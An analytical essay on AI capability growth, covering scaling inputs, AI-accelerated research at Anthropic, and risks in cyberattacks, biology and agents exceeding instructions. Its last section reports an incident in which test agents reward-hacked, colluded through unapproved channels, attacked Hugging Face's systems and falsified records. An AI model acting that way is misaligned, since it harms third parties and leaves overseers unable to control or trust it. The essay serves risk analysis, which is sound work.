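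Several of these obstacles would hinder an attacker much less than a company. Someone breaking into a computer network has a clear goal and gets quick feedback. They don't need a colleague's approval or code that others can maintain next year. A small group also has no departments to reorganise, though a government agency or a large criminal organisation would have some of the same trouble as a company.

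Missing context would slow an attacker, who may know nothing about the target's systems and can't ask the staff. Unreliability also matters when a failed attempt alerts a guarded target or ruins weeks of laboratory work. Unlike an outsider, an AI system acting against its operators from inside a company may already have access to the code, documents and tools through its job.

The defenders are ordinary organisations that face every one of these obstacles. They have to review a repair before installing it and make sure it doesn't break something else. The company with the mandate was also accepting about nine times as many changes that no person had read, some of which may contain security flaws. Slow adoption by businesses is weak evidence of safety, because the same delays can leave an attacker's targets unprepared.

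## What drives the growth and whether it can last

Slow adoption gives defenders little extra time if the models keep improving quickly. The improvement so far has come from training on text prediction, reinforcement learning, test-time compute, better algorithms and, most recently, the models' help with AI research. Any of these can stall while the others continue, as seems to have happened with text prediction at OpenAI between 2023 and late 2025.

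### Text prediction

Developers judge a base model by its perplexity on data that they kept out of its training. For each token, they take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss, is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities over all N tokens:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Suppose a model gave the next four tokens probabilities of 90%, 50%, 80% and 10%. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, so their average, L, is 0.83. Perplexity is e to the power of L, here 2.3. The model's average uncertainty was therefore the same as in a choice among 2.3 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have an L of zero.

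On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's figures in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. AI companies normally keep such figures secret. The test data is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table also draws on The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, and the perplexity column assumes natural logarithms.

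| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | productive use of a chain of thought |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | under 2.2 | major gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An upgraded model given open problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | a run of answers to long-standing questions |
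| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | unknown |

Small differences in loss compound over many tokens. Over 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 nats per token gives the actual text a probability about 3.3 million (e^15) times as high as a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

Pachocki argues that text prediction creates a model's abilities and that later training, including reinforcement learning, brings them out. Yue and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from tests that allowed many attempts per problem. But Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which ability would appear at which value of log-perplexity. Predicting a model's log-perplexity is therefore not yet enough to predict what it will be able to do.

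Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Perplexity began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was large. If the figures are right, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, came from training after the base model was built.

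The flat stretch may partly be a measurement artefact. OpenAI changed its token vocabulary with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If a file takes 1,000 tokens in the old vocabulary and 900 in the new one, a model that predicts the whole file equally well would see its loss per token rise from 0.91 to 1.01, so a real improvement could look like no change. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects an artefact in the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts it, though he notes that OpenAI admits the held-out data is small.

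Pachocki lists four weaknesses of the measure, which Mint's *Explained* sets out:

- **Comparison between companies is difficult**, because they use different test data and train on different mixtures.
- **Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about.** Its value lies in the new abilities that tend to follow when it falls.
- **It leaves out progress after text prediction.** A chain of thought makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.
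- **Nobody knows the floor.** Some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable, so L cannot reach zero.

Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to say how much room is left for improvement. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 removed a third of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.3, and 59% if it is 0.6. Pachocki expects gains in perplexity to shrink near the floor while each small gain brings a larger increase in ability, but he gives no way to test whether ability will increase that way.

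Scores from different companies may be at least roughly comparable. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief cautions against comparing scores from different laboratories directly, and that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove accuracy.

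Better prediction requires rapidly growing amounts of computation. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that a model's prediction error, or loss, fell roughly as compute to the power of −0.05. At that rate, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much (2^20). Large models also need more text than people have written for the public web, unless developers find good substitutes. Neither limit stopped progress in 2026. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its models' loss that year mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation.

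### Reinforcement learning and test-time compute

Reinforcement learning grew from a very small base, so developers could increase it tenfold without spending much. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, noted that the year's gains on hard benchmarks had come "largely without the need for larger training runs" (*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*). They took this as a sign that developers had further clever techniques to find, but it could equally mean that developers were using up a cheap, one-time gain.

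Khatri and colleagues (2025) tried to make such gains predictable in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They found that a model's pass rate R on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve as the compute C spent on reinforcement learning increases:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with C_mid at 10,000 processor-hours and B at 1, it reaches 40% after 10,000 hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000. Tripling the compute again adds less than three points.

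The early part of a stable training run predicted the rest well, including in one run of 100,000 hours. Some changes to the training method only made the model reach its ceiling sooner, while others raised the ceiling, as did using a larger model. Each ceiling in this study therefore applies only to one model, one method and one kind of problem. More training with an unchanged method eventually brings almost no improvement, but this doesn't show that reinforcement learning as a whole is close to its limit.

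Ord makes a more pessimistic case in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). He compared the two charts OpenAI published with o1 and found the one for training about half as steep as the one for test-time compute. On that reading, matching the gain from 100 times as much test-time compute takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He estimated that a gain the size of a GPT generation would take about a million times as much. One reason is that text prediction gives the network something to learn from at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning a long attempt at a problem may yield only a single pass or fail.

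Ord also argues that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to write longer chains of thought, which take extra compute for every question. Test-time compute is limited by how long users will wait, since some steps can't start until others finish.

In *How far can reasoning models scale?* (Epoch AI, 2025), Josh You argued that the computing power used for reasoning training could not keep growing tenfold every few months, because it would soon match that of the largest training runs. He expected it to grow more slowly after that, at the same pace as those runs. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Epoch AI, 2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. The price of last year's abilities can therefore fall even as the newest ones become more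 expensive. At the slowest of those rates, a result that costs $1,000 to produce would cost $111 a year later and about $12 a year after that.

### Algorithms, power, chips and money

Better algorithms let a model reach the same ability with less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), a paper from Epoch, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of text prediction had halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8-fold each year before counting any new chips. This progress could slow if good ideas become harder to find, or if researchers lack the chips to test them in large models, where methods that work in small ones sometimes fail.

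Physical limits look more distant than talk of shortages suggests. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Sevilla and colleagues (2024), also at Epoch, examined power, chip production, data and the delays inside very large training runs. They judged that a developer could probably carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, about 10,000 times the estimated size of GPT-4's. Electricity and chips were the tightest limits. A single site for such a run might draw one to five gigawatts, and the upper figure is several times the output of an ordinary power station.

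Growth in compute also depends on whether anyone will pay for it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate the cost grows tenfold every 2.6 years, reaching $10 billion around the end of 2029 and $100 billion in 2032. Few companies could spend $100 billion on one model. If investors stopped funding larger runs, growth in compute would slow before electricity ran short, and progress would depend much more on algorithms.

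### Epoch's capability index

Measuring the combined effect of these inputs is awkward because models keep saturating the benchmarks. Epoch's Capabilities Index gets around this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. It estimates an ability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, along with a slope α, so that the expected score is:

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and a model 20 points above it should score 88%. Two models can then be compared even if they were scored on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks.

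The index's units are arbitrary, since Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. A rise from 140 to 150 may matter more or less in practice than one from 150 to 160. The index is also too imprecise to rank models with close scores. In late 2025, Epoch gave Gemini 3 Pro 154.0 and GPT-5.2 152.0, with overlapping intervals of 151.5 to 158.4 and 149.0 to 157.0.

On one measure suited to showing long trends, the best score began to rise roughly twice as fast in 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of progress and checked which best predicted data that the curves had not used. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributes to reasoning models. A lasting increase in the rate of progress is hard to reconcile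 with the view that progress has already levelled off, but a single increase does not imply that the rate will keep rising.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Research by the models themselves is the factor most likely to change the rate of growth again. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much Claude was speeding up work at Anthropic, and it published its findings on 5 November. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency gains, and internal surveys, and it held about 15 staff interviews. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to models.

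The main result uses Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR therefore estimates that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. METR's overall estimate is that the pace doubled, but only for well-specified tasks. That estimate has a wider range because it allows for more than statistical error.

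METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but calls that number very uncertain. If it is right, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without it. Staff told METR that Claude mostly assists researchers and rarely makes a fully independent contribution.

Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking the most important part of the evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but said that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Both reasons are plausible, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement, and its team disagreed about how to read the evidence.

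METR also named ways it could be wrong. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the index covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, so progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually low, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates seem to have increased again lately, and the index has at times understated practical gains.

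Anthropic's own statements had been moving in the same direction. An earlier system card gave a median self-reported speed-up of 2 among heavy users and a mean above 3. The forum writer wunan did not believe these figures, given how badly METR's programmers had misjudged their own speed. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said the company was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but called fully autonomous self-improvement "not inevitable". The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 or more, and Haiku 5.5's card put it at 1.7. METR's figure is higher partly because it includes newer, unreleased models.

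The company had also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) of METR calculated that this implies a researcher's total output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Demirer and colleagues found a small rise in releases on GitHub, which is a reason for caution.

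Employees' estimates were far higher than any of these figures. In informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

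### Other explanations for the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But researchers also use chips to test ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster has every reason to buy more chips for their experiments. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

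software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If labour and compute both double, so does the pace. Doubling labour alone would raise it by only 46% (2^0.55 = 1.46), so AI help accounts for less than half of that acceleration. Tadepalli reaches the same conclusion about Anthropic, and says it does not depend on this particular equation. Even if AI caused the company to buy the extra chips, the distinction between labour and compute matters for forecasting, because a company can't keep doubling its experimental compute as easily as it can start more copies of a model.

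The equation also suggests why individuals could see a twelvefold gain while the company saw only a twofold one. Even if research labour had become 12 times as effective, software progress would be only about four times as fast with the same number of chips (12^0.55 = 3.9). Overall progress would speed up less, since some of it comes from larger training runs.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running forum thread, gives a different account. The 2024 jump in Epoch's index came mostly from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's models made no similar jump until late 2025. Each company's trend line became about twice as steep a single time. Since nobody credits AI assistants with OpenAI's jump, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's may also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

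The reinforcement learning explanation deserves more weight than Anthropic's employee polls. It explains the timing and fits METR's view that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It does not explain why people who saw the redacted evidence credited AI with most of the acceleration a year later. If reinforcement learning was the cause, Anthropic's line should stay roughly straight at its new slope, whereas if AI help is the cause, it should keep getting steeper as the models improve.

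OpenAI attributes its own 2026 gains mainly to research and compute, which is another reason not to apply METR's 80% to the whole industry. The two companies' gains may have different causes, or the companies may be dividing the credit differently.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI can speed up research for a while without setting off a self-sustaining process. A July 2026 note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on METR's website, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, introduces a paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. At its simplest, each doubling of ability makes research m times as fast, but the next doubling takes d times as much research because the easier ideas have already been found. Each doubling therefore takes d/m times as long as the one before.

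Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and d is 1.5. If m is 2, the next three doublings take 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months, and progress accelerates until something else limits it. If m is 1.2, they take 15, 19 and 23 months, and progress slows even though AI helps more each time.

The supply of chips can determine which of these happens. If each doubling of ability also doubled research labour while experimental compute stayed fixed, Greenblatt's equation would give an m of 1.46, just below the 1.5 needed. If compute doubled too, m would be 2. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured d or m well enough to tell which will happen. METR's result shows that AI can probably raise the pace considerably, but one doubling of the pace is compatible with either case.

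METR saw no limit in algorithms, data or compute that would stop further progress over the following 12 months. It was not very confident in this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. The public version of its findings leaves out the supporting analysis.

### How earlier predictions turned out

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next big model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up text-prediction training had levelled off. OpenAI's perplexity chart now suggests that these reports were largely right about text prediction at OpenAI. Soon after they appeared, reinforcement learning delivered some of the largest gains yet, so people who had taken the reports to mean that the models would stop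 improving were wrong.

Talk of a slowdown returned after 7 August 2025, when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) promised "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models" but many users noticed little difference. That December, Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) argued that most people could no longer see the progress because the models already answered ordinary questions well enough. The gains were mainly in programming agents, and METR's time horizon for the best model had grown about fourfold over the year.

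Forecasters with good records also underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, whose past predictions were unusually accurate, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. More recently, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

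Forecasts of fast progress have also been wrong. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a company whose AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. Early in 2026, they judged that progress in 2025 had been roughly two thirds as fast as in the scenario. After METR's report, Mowshowitz judged that actual progress was several months ahead of the scenario. The comparison is loose because the scenario's multiplier covers only algorithmic progress, while METR's covers all progress.

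Analysts using the same kind of index also disagreed about how much Claude Mythos Preview had improved. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the model's jump on the index into a 50% time horizon of 87 hours, while Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, got about 40. METR's tasks were too short to show which estimate was closer. Todd also expected a time horizon of about six hours at 80% reliability, which Naam later put at about four.

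The record therefore supports continued growth more than a plateau, but it doesn't justify extrapolating every steep rise, including the latest, as if nothing will slow. People who predicted a plateau usually had evidence that one input was slowing but didn't allow for another taking over.

### Current forecasts

The fastest forecasts concern AI research. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This would mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human involvement, which goes much further than speeding up human researchers.

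Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rush of basic advances in text-prediction training "as soon as 2027". OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028. That date is the company's own goal rather than an independent estimate, though OpenAI has more information than outsiders do.

People who use the tools expect more gradual growth. In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. That would be a 25% rise in a year, after a 54% rise the year before. These figures are also self-reported, but they come from people who see the models' mistakes every day.

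Forecasts of much slower progress are usually about when machines could do all human work. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, before reasoning models existed. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. When the question was instead when machines could fully automate every occupation, the forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Machines that met the first condition could seemingly meet the second, so the 69-year gap probably comes more from the wording of the questions than from the technology.

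## What better reasoning adds to particular dangers

Forecasts of general ability don't predict how likely a particular harm is, because better reasoning makes it more likely only if reasoning was what people lacked. Someone without a laboratory, for example, gains little from a better plan for using one. How much better reasoning adds to the danger differs greatly between cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that go beyond their instructions.

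### Cyberattacks

Breaking into a company's network takes many steps, and each depends on what the attacker learned from the one before. Ordinary software has long been able to try single, well-known weaknesses automatically, but deciding what to do next and recovering when something fails used to require a skilled person. Better reasoning should help an attacker most with those two tasks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this skill on a simulated company network. A complete takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude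 Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step simulated network in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also finished a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step network in three of ten. With only ten attempts per model, six successes against three don't show that Mythos Preview is more skilled. But The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly complete the whole simulation.

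Small gains in reliability matter here because errors compound. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model with a 96.3% chance of completing each step would finish 30% of the time, and one with a 98.4% chance would finish 60% of the time. Few tests of a single skill could detect that difference in per-step success.

AISI also calculates time horizons for cybersecurity, using shorter tasks that each test a narrow skill. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI doesn't know whether they began a faster trend or were exceptions, partly because its test has too few hard tasks.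 Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved them all on every attempt.

These results come from simulated networks with no active defenders. The model starts with access to the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. On a defended network, one failed attempt might end the attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

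### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI has tested its models on better-protected software. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs, has a level called Critical. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

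OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the main evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI suspects contamination, because in one task the model recalled a different flaw from the one it had been given. OpenAI therefore also had Astra look for unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system. Experts supervised for safety but gave no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. The operating system also took 12 hours.

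An outside company reached a more cautious conclusion. Irregular, which tests AI systems for offensive cyber ability, gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these results:

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, all challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
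| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Long attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The flat evasion score may matter as much as the gains, since an intruder on a guarded network has to avoid detection.

Both findings can be correct, because OpenAI and Irregular chose different targets and OpenAI let Astra run as many as 64 helper agents at once. But OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against "many" protected systems, and the examples it published from its own experts are one browser and one operating system. OpenAI rated Astra Critical because it judged that the ability would extend further. Erring in that direction is sensible given how large the harm could be, but it is not the same as measuring such attacks on defended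 networks.

Safeguards limit most users' access to this ability. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests that try to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. The requests it doesn't refuse would still have to get past separate filters. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

Such restrictions help only for a limited time. Developers of open-weight models publish the model's weights, so users can run it without the developer's filters. The Decoder puts these models about seven months behind the leading closed ones on AISI's 32-step network. Price is hardly an obstacle, since a full-length test cost AISI about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open.

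Defenders can use the same skill. Over two weeks, AISI had several leading models search a test copy of its own research platform for configuration mistakes. The models helped find several real problems, which staff fixed. OpenAI and Irregular also reported the flaws Astra found to the software's maintainers. The UK government has tried such models in its own cyber defence, though the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI leaves the lab* cautions that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a model will perform well in real use.

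Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends largely on speed. A defender who finds a flaw first can remove it for good. But ordinary organisations are slow to install fixes, and models would favour attackers for as long as they find flaws faster than people can fix them.

### Biological weapons

Making a biological weapon takes planning, materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. A novice may follow a written procedure correctly and still fail because they don't notice that the cells look slightly wrong and nobody is there to tell them. Biologists call this kind of skill tacit knowledge. If lacking it is the main obstacle, a model that reasons well removes only part of the difficulty.

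Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a laboratory between June and August 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 77 of 153 people with little laboratory experience to use language models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

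The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among all participants, the two groups did not differ significantly on any individual task either, though 68.8% of the group with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others.

The models may still have helped a little. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that access to a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. People with models also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. The researchers planned this analysis only after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

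So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. The lack of a significant difference is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one.

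The participants' behaviour helps explain the result. Those with access to models averaged 23 prompts a day, but heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter ones. Two in five people with access never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Participants with and without access rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy sample looks like. On the task that required the most analysis, the models frequently gave wrong answers, which novices could not easily spot.

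The trial understates what a capable attacker could do today, because the models are more than a year old and many of the participants had little skill in using them. But the researchers also made the work easier by supplying a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, dividing the work into separate tasks and switching off the models' safety filters. A real novice would have to arrange all of that, and then join the tasks together, without attracting attention.

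OpenAI based its later decisions on different evidence. It treats Astra as High in biology, a level for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. The company used four sets of questions about laboratory problems and set each threshold from the scores of human experts. Because Astra refuses some dangerous questions, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

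| Questions about | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes three of the four thresholds, but it passes the one for tacit knowledge only if OpenAI counts every question it declined as correct. The resulting score is a reasonable upper limit to use in a safety decision, but it is a poor estimate of Astra's ability. OpenAI calls the High classification a precaution and says that further laboratory trials might change it.

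A model would be rated Critical in biology if it could help an expert create a new and highly dangerous threat, or complete the whole process without people. Astra passed none of the four tests for this. One test involves predicting how well altered viruses package their genetic material. Astra scored 0.528 on it, against 0.529 for GPT-5.6 Sol and a threshold of 0.600. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, Astra set a record on virology questions, roughly matched Sol on a set about human pathogens and did worse than Sol on a third set. None of these results shows a jump from Sol to Astra like the one in cybersecurity.

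Virologists averaged 22.1% on the virology questions, less than half of Astra's score. That comparison alone doesn't show that a novice with a model could work like a virologist. Models available in 2025 had also done well on such questions, but they made little difference in the laboratory trial.

### Systems that go beyond their instructions

A system can cause harm that nobody asked for only if it has both the ability and some inclination to break its limits. Reasoning supplies the ability, and the way developers train reasoning models can create the inclination.

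In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an attempt that passes the check by cheating gets the same reward as an honest success. The problem is worse when a task has no honest solution. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at such a task, and one cheats and passes. The formula DeepSeek used gives the cheating attempt an advantage of +3.87 and each honest failure −0.26, so the model can learn only to cheat from that task.

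OpenAI's agents did something similar in July 2026, and this time they broke into another company's internal systems. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks them to turn known software flaws into working attacks. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records for METR and Redwood Research and found that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on the other company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

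The agents were trying to get a passing score. An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's tasks cannot be solved by the method the instructions require, and many agents had concluded that their own task was one of them. They began working together on ways to fool the scoring program and aimed to learn how it worked from data at Hugging Face. In a shorter post, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

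The agents' motive is limited comfort to Hugging Face. The agents had been instructed to use only one method, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the agents active on their shared message board joined in. Agents also falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 records. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

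OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* reports that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the attack a day later. It also quotes the company calling the incident a "warning shot". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier cases in which models had broken out of their test environments.

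Faulty test conditions partly explain what happened. OpenAI had set impossible tasks, reduced the models' safeguards and left the agents able to reach each other through a shared system. With better isolation, this attack would probably have failed at the start.

The conditions don't explain why so many agents chose to cheat. Huckins (2026) writes in *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* that OpenAI reported having inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with each other. Agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May, two months before the attack. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, had already suspected that training with verifiable rewards was the key to the incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls reward hacking a common problem in training and evaluations, and lists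 persistence as a valuable quality that can make misaligned behaviour worse. Developers want a model to keep trying when a problem is hard, but this persistence is dangerous when the only way to solve the problem is forbidden.

The details warrant some caution because the outside investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI set the dates they could cover and agreed the list of questions with them. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on that model. They acknowledge that the model made mistakes and could have misled them. The rest of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI never intended for customers, so the incident can't show how often released products would behave this way.

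### Tests after the incident

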